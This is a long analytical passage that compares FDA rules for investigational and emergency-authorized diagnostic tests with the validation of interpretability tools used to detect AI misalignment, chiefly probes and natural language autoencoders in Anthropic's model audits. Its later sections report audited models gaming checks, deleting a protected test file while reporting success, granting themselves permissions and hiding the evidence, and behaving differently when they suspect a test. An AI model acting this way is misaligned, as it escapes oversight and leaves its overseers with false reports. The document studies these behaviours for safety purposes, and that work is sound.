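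The protocol should describe how the trial will use the test results and how common the marker is among the patients. It generally doesn't need detailed information about the test's performance, because the reviewers are deciding how much supervision the study needs, and that depends mostly on what would happen if a result were wrong. The study is partly meant to measure how often wrong results occur.

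A test's approval for one use does not cover other uses. In the 2017 draft's example, a test is approved for measuring the protein HER2 in breast cancer patients to decide whether they should receive the drug trastuzumab. If a trial uses the test to make the same decision for lung cancer patients, the test is investigational again.

That draft applied Part 812 to a test regardless of who made it. Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust* (2025) examines the Texas ruling on laboratory-developed tests. Since that ruling, an assay that a hospital designs and runs itself may fall outside the rules.

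### A probe under investigational rules

Suppose the team that found the "concealment" feature has trained a probe on it and now wants to know how often the probe is right. Reading activations from stored transcripts is about as invasive as testing leftover blood. Steering, however, changes the model's computation, much as some devices introduce energy into a patient. Steering a private copy does no harm, but the team should get a separate review before steering a model that is serving users.

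Under the confirmation rule, the team could run the probe on real models before release. If the probe flagged a model, the developer would have to investigate. The release decision would rest on a different method whether or not the probe flagged the model.

The team would also have to write down its plan beforehand. For medical tests, the FDA recommends that the protocol state the design, objectives, performance goals or hypotheses, and statistical analysis, and it considers it generally inappropriate to draw conclusions from after-the-fact hypotheses. For a probe, the plan would need to specify at least the layer of the network it reads, the prompts, the cutoff, how many flagged transcripts it takes to flag a model, and the confirming method.

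Without such a plan, the number of probes a team runs and its choice of which to report can change the result, even by accident. If a team tries 20 probes with independent errors, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one flags a sound model is 64%. The opposite mistake, passing a misaligned model, is more tempting near a launch. If the team runs three independent probes, each with a sensitivity of 90%, and reports whichever one found nothing, a misaligned model will pass 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single probe. The agency's advice on outliers applies here too. The main analysis should include every observation, and any analysis that leaves some out should be supplementary.

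A probe would change category in the same way as the cancer assay. While the team only logs its scores for later study, a wrong score harms nobody. If people use the scores to choose which transcripts to read, errors waste some time and hide some problems, but other checks remain. If the team uses the score to decide whether to release the model, a false negative could lead it to release a misaligned model to millions of users. Someone outside the team should have to approve that last change, even if the probe is the same. A probe validated on one model would become investigational again on its successor, like the HER2 test in lung cancer.

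Current practice could borrow most directly from the rules on reporting failures. A developer that wanted its probe to count as evidence would disclose the planted flaws the probe missed, the harmless prompts it flagged and the times other methods contradicted it. If a model turned out to be misaligned after the probe had cleared it, the developer would have ten working days to tell its reviewers. The developer would not have to publish everything. The FDA generally keeps an exemption confidential until the company discloses it or the device is approved, so a company can report a failure to reviewers without revealing it to competitors.

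Part 812 also bars sponsors from promoting an investigational device, representing it as safe or effective, or unduly prolonging an investigation. If the data show that a high-risk device cannot qualify for approval, the sponsor must promptly end the study. A similar rule would stop developers from calling a method experimental for years while relying on it.

The ethics board is harder to reproduce. A company could set up a committee with the power to block a use of the probe, but its members would need some independence from the launch schedule. Consent hardly translates at all, because the people at risk from a false negative are the model's users and the public, and nobody can ask them all for consent. The inspection rules fit better, since the FDA can inspect a sponsor's own laboratory like any other study site.

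### When no established test exists

All of this assumes that there is an established test to confirm the signal with, and hidden misalignment has none.

The FDA has considered a similar problem, using the example of a test that detects a viral infection before the body has made antibodies. If the established tests look for antibodies, they will miss the patients the new test is designed to find. They are therefore inadequate as confirmation, and the study loses its exemption. The study also isn't exempt if no established test exists and doctors act on the new one, and the sponsor then needs FDA approval if the risk is significant. The agency thus allows doctors to use an unconfirmed result under more supervision, but doesn't accept it as a diagnosis.

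Interpretability is in much the same position, because its main attraction is that it might reveal misalignment before the model's behaviour does. The closest thing to an established test is a behavioural one, in which evaluators put the model in situations where it could misbehave and observe what it does. The flagged model in the earlier example had a 15% chance of being misaligned. Suppose a behavioural test catches only 20% of misaligned models, since most of them behave well when tested, and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If its errors are independent of the probe's, a positive result raises the chance to about 78%, far above the 20% threshold for halting, while a negative result lowers it only to about 13%.

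Behavioural evidence can therefore confirm a signal much better than it can dismiss one. A developer that closed its inquiry after a clean behavioural test would make the same mistake as a doctor who ruled out an early infection because the patient had no antibodies. The doctor can repeat the test once antibodies have had time to form, but a misaligned model may behave well in every test and misbehave only after release.

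A developer can improve on this by using the signal to decide what to test. If the probe was most active when the model reported on its own failed work, the team can build many situations of that kind. If this raised the behavioural test's sensitivity to 60%, with the same false-positive rate, a negative result would lower the chance of misalignment to about 7%. That is a much better reason to relax, though someone would have to measure the sensitivity to know that it had reached 60%.

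Model organisms, with their planted flaws, can help with that measurement. Their medical equivalent is a contrived specimen, such as blood to which a laboratory has added the substance the test detects. The FDA allows these when a disease is rare or when a study needs samples close to the cutoff. Whether it accepts them depends on how well they represent real specimens and whether the test's performance on them reflects what users can expect.

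Model organisms may not meet that standard. A laboratory can compare its spiked blood with blood from infected patients, but researchers have no agreed collection of naturally misaligned frontier models with which to compare a planted flaw. A flaw planted in a few days of training may be much easier to detect than one that developed over months. The samples are also small. If a method finds the flaw in ten out of ten independent organisms, its sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten organisms made from the same original model are not really independent, and the FDA warns about a similar problem when a study tests the same patient repeatedly. Even a perfect score would validate only the method, and any particular reading on a new model would still need to be confirmed by other evidence about that model.

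Under Part 812, the FDA can also allow doctors to use an investigational device on patients outside the trial, including for diagnosis, when a serious disease has no satisfactory test or treatment. A controlled trial of that use must be under way or complete, and the sponsor must be pursuing approval with due diligence. The agency can withdraw permission if the sponsor stops doing so, or if the wider use interferes with the trial. By analogy, a developer could restrict a model based on a signal that nobody can yet confirm, as long as it was also running a proper study of the method.

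## Emergency authorization of diagnostic tests

The rules for investigational tests assume that doctors can wait for an established method to confirm a result and that sponsors can wait for approval of a study. In an epidemic of a new disease, there is no established method, and delays lead to deaths. For such emergencies, section 564 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA issue an emergency use authorization for a test that nobody has fully validated, and doctors may then act on the results. In 2020 the agency also let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without any authorization, a decision that two of its senior officials later called a mistake.

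### What section 564 requires

Before the FDA can authorize a test for emergency use, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must declare that circumstances justify the emergency use of that kind of product, such as tests for a particular virus. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires the declaration to rest on a finding such as a public health emergency that threatens national security, or a "significant potential" for one. The FDA then decides product by product which ones to authorize.

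To authorize a test, the FDA must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also find it reasonable to believe that the test "may be effective", and that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks. Devices ordinarily need a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Section 564 calls for data from well-controlled trials only "if available", so the FDA can authorize a test that has not been through such a trial.

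An authorization comes with conditions. As far as is practicable, doctors and patients must be told that the test is authorized for emergency use, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse the test. The maker must keep records that the government can inspect, and someone must monitor and report harm. The FDA can add further conditions, such as limits on who may perform the test or a requirement to collect more data on how well it works.

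The authorization lasts until the Secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The FDA must review it periodically and may revise or revoke it if the emergency is over, if the test no longer meets the criteria, or if public health otherwise requires it. A test can therefore lose its authorization because the FDA has approved a better one, even if the test performs as well as before. If an authorization has lasted more than a year, the government must tell the maker in writing what is preventing ordinary approval and what the government and the maker should each do to address it.

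The statute also provides that authorized use is not a clinical investigation, so the investigational rules about confirming each result don't apply. The main difference from the lower tiers is that an authorized emergency test can guide care by itself, because the disease is dangerous and doctors have nothing better.

### The antibody tests of March 2020

The Secretary's declaration for COVID-19 tests took effect on 4 February 2020, and the FDA authorized the first test for the virus the same day. The supply of tests was soon far too small. On 29 February the agency let specialized laboratories start using their own tests before authorization. Each laboratory had to validate its test, notify the FDA, apply for authorization within about 15 days, and confirm its first five positive and five negative results with an authorized test.

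Antibody tests, also called serology tests, detect the body's response to an infection, so they can show that somebody has probably had the virus but not whether they have it now. On 16 March the FDA adopted a much looser policy for them. A company could sell an antibody test if it had done its own validation, notified the agency, and made sure that test reports carried warnings that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that nobody should use the result to diagnose or exclude an infection. The company did not have to apply for authorization or send in its data. The FDA had not applied section 564's criteria to these tests, and legally it was only saying that it did not intend to object.

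In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, two senior FDA officials, Shah and Shuren (2020), later gave the agency's reasons. Antibody tests were not meant for diagnosing current infections, so an error seemed less dangerous. Early use could help answer questions about whole populations, such as how far the virus had spread. The policy was also meant to keep the tests in laboratories with the expertise to judge them, and some of those laboratories did run their own validation before choosing a kit. Much the same reasoning applies to research-use-only products, which are lightly regulated because the label rules out the dangerous use.

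By the end of March, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA that they were selling antibody tests, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. By the end of April there were 164. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that established diagnostics companies were competing with sellers of scar lotion, and that one firm, Bodysphere, falsely announced that it had an emergency authorization. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%.

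West and colleagues argue that the FDA made this worse by listing the tests on its website, which gave them undeserved legitimacy. Demand was also very high. In late March, 113 members of Congress had sent a letter urging the government to deploy antibody tests quickly, describing them as a way for people to prove their immunity. At the time, nobody knew how much protection antibodies gave or how long it lasted. Many people nevertheless took a positive result as permission to stop distancing, a use the FDA had not planned for.

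### Performance minimums and what they guarantee

The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May. Commercial manufacturers had 10 business days to apply for authorization and submit their validation data, but laboratories that developed their own antibody tests still did not have to apply. The agency also set minimums of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. West and colleagues report that manufacturers had to show this performance on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples.

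A test that only just met these figures would have been a poor guide for most individuals in the spring of 2020, even though the figures sound high. If 5% of a population has had the virus, 500 out of 10,000 people have antibodies, and the test finds 450 of them. It also gives false positives for 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475 people. So only 450 of the 925 positives, or about 49%, are correct. If 20% of the population had been infected, 82% of the positives would be correct.

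One authorized test, ADVAITE's RapCov, came very close to these numbers. The FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* lists its sensitivity as 90.0% and its specificity as 95.2%. The agency estimates that 49.6% of the test's positive results would be correct at 5% prevalence. But that estimate is based on only 30 positive and 104 negative samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 26.7% to 71.1%.

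The agency advised places with few infections to run a second test, typically one that looks for antibodies to a different viral protein. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it confirms 405 of the 450 correct positives and only about 24 of the 475 wrong ones, so about 94% of the double positives are correct. Confirmation therefore still helps a great deal when both methods are immature.

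### Independent evaluation and withdrawals

Until that spring, the FDA had relied on test makers' own data. The National Cancer Institute then assembled a panel of 30 frozen blood samples with antibodies and 80 without, and ran companies' kits on it. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, the agency's head of in vitro diagnostics, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021 that this was the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform authorizations.

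The FDA authorized an antibody test from the company Chembio on 14 April 2020. It revoked the authorization on 16 June because several sets of data indicated that the test gave more false results than expected. According to *FDA yanks EUA for serology test* (Fulton, 2020), this was the first revocation for a COVID-19 antibody test.

By 1 February 2021, the FDA had removed 225 tests from the list of those on sale without authorization, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, according to Shuren and Stenzel's article, as excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). By June 2021, removals had reached 266. By comparison, the FDA had issued 79 individual authorizations for antibody tests by late May, and by June it had revoked two for poor performance.

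The comparison somewhat overstates how much better the authorized tests were. The agency removed a test from the list if its maker failed to apply in time or withdrew its application, so some of the 266 may have worked well. Revoking an authorization also takes longer, since the maker gets a chance to dispute the findings. Even so, a difference that large suggests that prior review kept many bad tests out. West and colleagues also note that the FDA banned further distribution of inaccurate tests but did not recall those already sold, so removal came too late for some customers.

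Shuren and Stenzel accepted much of the blame. They wrote that other factors may have driven the flood of tests, but that the March policy "allowed it to happen". *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) lists some of those factors, including the Trump administration's enthusiasm for antibody tests as a way to help reopen the economy and a rule that insurers had to cover them at no cost to patients. With hindsight, the two officials would not have let companies sell antibody tests without FDA review, even within the limits of the March policy, but they still supported authorizing tests on less evidence than the agency normally requires.

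### What the reviews of the emergency process found

In March 2021 the FDA hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to assess its handling of emergency authorizations for COVID-19 tests. The final report, published in the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*, mainly covers tests for the virus itself. It is favorable to the FDA and lists the agency's rapid policy changes among its best practices, but some of the details reflect less well on the agency.

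Between February and May 2020, the FDA authorized 59 tests on the basis of contrived samples, because few developers could get specimens from real patients. It later found that some kinds of contrived sample had masked faults in some tests. Each authorization also required the developer to promise further evidence. Developers had to run their tests on reference material that the FDA recommended, and the agency had a standard panel ready in May. By December, 48 of the 195 developers had supplied no usable results. Most of them had never said where to send the panel or had never returned data. None of the 48 lost its authorization for this. Booz Allen also could not tell how well manufacturers and laboratories were complying with the requirement to report false results.

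The system worked better when evidence of a fault did reach the agency. Data from routine use showed that a Becton Dickinson test had a false-positive rate of about 3%. The FDA worked with the company to change the labelling, and in July 2020 it recommended that laboratories confirm positive results with a different authorized test. This in effect moved the test partway back towards the investigational tier without taking it off the market.

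Workload was part of the problem. Submissions peaked at more than 550 in April 2020. Among applications the FDA eventually granted, the median review time rose from one day for those received in February to 60 days for those received in May. Booz Allen recommended a computer system suited to emergency applications, a plan for moving staff, and a framework for validating tests for new pathogens, and the FDA agreed with all three. The FDA added that the government should consider building the capacity to evaluate tests independently before the next outbreak, which Shuren and Stenzel had also wanted.

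*FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, was more critical. According to MedTech Dive, it found that the FDA had made "calculated decisions" to increase the supply of tests, sometimes accepting lower accuracy or insufficient validation data. That same year GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start and stop tolerating unauthorized tests.

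Under the FDA's nonbinding *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025), the agency will decide whether to tolerate unauthorized tests in an emergency by weighing how urgently people need tests, what a false result could do, whether authorized tests can meet the demand, and what might limit the harm from errors, such as confirmatory testing or a maker's good record. It intends to stop tolerating unauthorized tests once there are enough authorized ones. The FDA has therefore kept the option that Shuren and Stenzel regretted using for antibody tests, though it now expects serology tests to be appropriate in an emergency only rarely. The guidance gives no numerical threshold for when to start or stop tolerating unauthorized tests.

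### How long temporary authority lasts

The test authorizations outlasted the COVID-19 public health emergency, which expired on 11 May 2023, because they depend on the separate declaration under section 564. The FDA continued to revoke some individually, including two that it announced in January 2026 (*Revocation of Two Authorizations of Emergency Use of In Vitro Diagnostic Devices*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use. According to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, the declarations for tests and other devices end on 26 December 2026, and the remaining authorizations end with them. If the agency has accepted a maker's ordinary marketing application by then, it does not intend to object to continued sales while it decides.

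That is nearly seven years after the first COVID-19 authorization, and others have lasted longer. In July 2026 the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page still listed a test for H7N9 influenza that it first authorized in April 2013. There may be good reasons, since the threat of a pandemic remains and a maker can hardly run a large trial with few patients. But a maker that can already sell its test has less reason to finish the work. After a year, the law requires the government to explain the obstacles, but no one has to overcome them.

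### Acting on an immature interpretability signal

An AI developer could face a similar emergency. Suppose its "concealment" probe flags a model that already has millions of users. Behavioural tests find nothing, which proves little, and a proper study of the probe would take two months. Research-use-only rules would forbid the developer to act on the flag, and investigational rules would make it wait for confirmation, which no existing method can provide.

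Section 564 lifts a prohibition but doesn't require anyone to use an authorized test. A developer needs no permission to restrict its own model, so an emergency rule for interpretability would have to impose a duty instead. Once the rule was in force, the developer would have to restrict a flagged model while the study ran.

The earlier arithmetic supports such a rule. When the probe's false-positive rate was equally likely to be 1% or 20%, a flag meant about an 8% chance of misalignment, well below the 20% threshold for a halt. But suppose that limiting the model's access to tools would avert 60 of the 80 units of harm from a misaligned model and would cause a loss of 4 units if the model were sound. The threshold for that restriction is 4 ÷ (4 + 60), or about 6%, so the flag justifies it. The developer should then halt the model if the study finds a false-positive rate of 1%, and lift the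 restriction if it finds a rate of 20%.

People other than the probe's makers, perhaps a risk committee of the board, should issue the declaration. They would explain what harm the model could do, why a delay is dangerous, and why no adequate method is available. The analogy is weakest here, because in 2020 nobody needed an antibody test to know there was an epidemic, whereas a probe may be the only sign that a model is misaligned. If the declaration relied on the probe's reading, an immature method would be used to justify its own authorization. A sounder basis is the model's capabilities and access, which the developer can establish without the probe. This would correspond to the statute's "significant potential" for an emergency.

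A separate decision would then cover the probe. "May be effective" is a low standard, but a feature that a team labeled after reading forty texts probably wouldn't meet it. A probe might, if it had found most of the planted flaws in model organisms it was not trained on and had rarely flagged older models with long, clean records. Somebody outside the team should run that check on a collection of models the team has never seen. The National Cancer Institute's frozen samples are a precedent, and the lesson from 2020 is to assemble the collection before anyone needs it. Contrived samples concealed faults in the diagnostic tests, which is a reason not to rely on model organisms alone.

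The conditions could follow the statute fairly closely. The authorization would name the model, the cutoff and the restrictions that a flag triggers. Everyone who acted on a reading would receive the probe's known error rates and a statement of what nobody has measured. The developer would log every flag, report every case where other evidence contradicted the probe, and carry out the study.

That last condition needs an enforcement mechanism, as the 48 missing sets of panel results show. The natural penalty for a test maker is losing the authorization. This could reward an AI developer, because an expensive restriction might lapse along with the probe's authority. A developer that lets the study fall behind schedule should therefore keep the restriction until the results arrive, even if the authorization's expiry date passes first.

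Grounds for revocation would include a failed independent evaluation, the arrival of a better method, and the end of the circumstances in the declaration. Revoking the probe's authority would require the developer to review every decision that had relied on it, including decisions to leave a model alone, and would not show that the model was sound. The review should avoid repeating the FDA's failure to recall the antibody tests already sold.

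A developer might also want to use the emergency rule in the other direction, to release a new model because an immature probe had found nothing. It could argue that the stakes were high, a competitor was about to launch, and no better test existed. The antibody tests are a good reason to refuse, because their most worrying errors were false positives, which reassured people that they had already had the virus. The argument also seems to fail the statute's requirement that there be no adequate alternative, since a developer that can't tell whether its new model is safe can usually delay the release.

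## Natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's model audits

Anthropic already acts on interpretability signals that nobody has fully validated. In 2026 it began using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into English, in safety audits of its Claude models. Auditors can read the output without special training. It sometimes describes deception, but many of its details are wrong, and nobody knows how often it misstates a model's intentions.

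### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as two language models, both copied from the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token (a word or part of a word) and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

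Training had two stages. A language model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word, so the first stage used examples. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones that led to the most accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor kept learning from the same descriptions. The model under study didn't change.

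The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

Unlike a probe, an NLA needs no labels, so it can reveal something the auditor never thought to look for. But it generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical and auditors have to sample.

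### How a false description can reconstruct well

Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. In one of the paper's examples, the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name was wrong, but it presumably still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean royal history. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can contain enough.

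*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an NLA can earn a good reconstruction score while most of its claims are implausible. It compares two NLAs for a small model, one trained on Claude's usual guesses and the other on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The first reached a score of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The model was old and the training set small, and Anthropic's own NLAs do much better, but these results still show that a reconstruction score can't serve as validation.

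Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one publicly released NLA, using its own reconstructor to judge descriptions of activations. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with one claim changed to a false one, it ranked the correct description higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. Auditors often need to make this harder distinction, for example between a model that deletes a file to tidy up and one that deletes it to hide something. Denamganaï tested only claims that could be checked against the transcript, which should be the easy ones to judge.

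The two halves of an NLA might also come to pass information through the descriptions in a code that no human reader would notice. This doesn't seem to have happened yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly.

### What the validation covers

The May 2026 paper includes five tests in which the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain. The NLA descriptions for three Claude models became more informative during training in every test, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably score well too. The tests therefore show that training improves the descriptions, but not that the descriptions reveal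 anything hidden.

An auditing benchmark comes closer to the intended use. Its target is a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to misbehave. It was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% with other tools.

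That is a real improvement, but it comes from a single target, and the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. It also depended on the NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found the relevant concept. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not the motive that connected them. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

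The paper edits the descriptions to test whether they are causally related to what the model does next. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

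Another edit is more convincing because the changed word was not the answer. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the result, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random pattern. But the set-up is fragile, and the original behaviour doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

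False claims are common even in the best NLA. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In each, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. The descriptions were still useful, because a judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

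All these error rates come from comparing claims with the text the model was reading. Claims about the model's intentions can't be checked that way, so their error rate, which matters most for safety, is still unknown.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, offer indirect evidence about it. They gave an agent a transcript of naturally occurring behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Access to an NLA didn't improve the agent's predictions for either of two open models. The NLA's output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Several of these researchers also helped to develop NLAs, which makes the negative result more credible. NLAs do better with planted secrets. Blasi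 Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the hidden word from most of the models they tested that had been trained to conceal one.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. In one transcript, references to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts in five languages, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it did so, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

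This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is the best-corroborated audit finding because the training data are a different kind of evidence from the activations. The paper doesn't report whether correcting the data stopped the behaviour.

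In the same audit, further investigation made one signal less alarming. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the NLA descriptions at that point referred to deception. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features influence an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool. Because the references to deception appeared only at the answer itself, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

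Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls the technique "activation oracles". It lists some increases in misaligned behaviour but says that none affected the deployment assessment, and Anthropic released the model.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Evaluation awareness matters because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. To measure it in Opus 4.6, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the NLA description of any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, though it never wrote down any suspicion in the latter test. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

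The comparison with real traffic gives a useful estimate of false positives, but the conversations differ from the benchmarks in subject and style. A description such as "coding assistant evaluation task" may merely reflect that the text looks like a benchmark. The researchers therefore tried to change how suspicious the model should be, first by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise. They also steered the model towards and away from a pattern associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose and fell accordingly. Both results fit real awareness, but the rewriting also changed the style of the text, and the steering added the pattern that the NLA was supposed to detect. The evidence supports using the measure to compare evaluations, as the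 researchers recommend, but doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested 26% of the time.

The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicions more often than the NLA measure detected them. The 50 sampled tokens covered only a small part of each response, and even tokens right next to a written suspicion showed no sign of it.

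Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Mythos Preview, with a different sampling method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that 7.6% of turns in simulated audits showed awareness, most of it unspoken, compared with seven of about 2,700 turns in internal coding sessions. A separately built probe correlated only weakly with the NLA. Anthropic also ran behavioural tests while suppressing the relevant patterns in an early version of the model. The awareness readings led to more investigation, but Anthropic does not describe any resulting restriction.

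### Cheating and avoiding detection

During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway, and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions at that point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", though the model had written nothing about being graded.

In another task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. NLA descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was still inclined to trust the NLA because the references were so frequent, and suspected that its sparse autoencoder was too limited to represent the concept.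 Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about graders affected the model's behavior.

In a third episode, during internal use, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. It explained in a code comment that the removal would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA labelled the step "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation were active at the same time.

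In all three episodes, the misconduct was visible in the transcript. Anyone who read the script could see that the variable was false. The NLA added an interpretation of the motive, which has the least support, since the sparse autoencoder uses activations from the same model and its feature names are guesses too. A developer could justify fixing the training task based on the behaviour alone.

Anthropic reports that it did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners largely because the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, not because of these readings. Anthropic kept looking for the same pattern in later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders "trends worth watching", and Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of both for Claude Mythos 5.

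### When repeated readings count as evidence

Section 4.5.1 of the Mythos Preview system card contains a rule for interpreting NLA output. If the verbalizer consistently mentions a concept, especially at several token positions, Anthropic regards this as "solid evidence" that the model's activations represent the concept. The rule sets no minimum number of mentions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred were more likely to be true. This gives some support for relying on recurring claims, but the claims tested were again about the text.

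Repeated readings from one NLA are closer to rerunning a blood test on the same sample than to confirming the result by a second method. Repetition works well against random errors. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a grader at 5% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would do so at all three chosen tokens only once in 8,000 times. But the errors are probably not independent, because something in the transcript, such as a file called "test", could cause the same mistake at many tokens.

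The conclusion the rule allows is also narrower than it may sound, because a model can represent the concept of cheating while reading about cheating or deciding against it.

### The duties this record supports

A developer should be obliged to record and investigate an unconfirmed NLA reading that suggests misalignment. The language case shows that these investigations can succeed, and Anthropic advises corroborating NLA findings with independent methods. If the investigation confirms the reading, the duty to restrict or halt should depend on the combined evidence. A temporary restriction may be reasonable in the meantime if the stakes are high and the restriction would cause little disruption, but nobody has measured the error rates needed to calculate a threshold for it.

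The evidence doesn't support halting on an NLA reading alone. In the earlier example, 1% of models were misaligned and the developer would halt if the probability of misalignment reached 20%. If an NLA audit had a sensitivity of 15%, a positive result would reach that threshold only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.6%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 500 aligned models with no false positives. At a sensitivity of 60%, the limit would be about 2.4%, and about 120 models would be enough. The published benchmark has only one target, which is misaligned, so it can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

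A developer also shouldn't be reassured when an NLA finds nothing. As in the research-use-only example, a clean result from a method that misses most misaligned models barely lowers the probability of misalignment. The benchmark's 15% comes from a demanding task in which the auditor had to find the root cause. An NLA might more often reveal that something was wrong, but somebody would need to measure how often.

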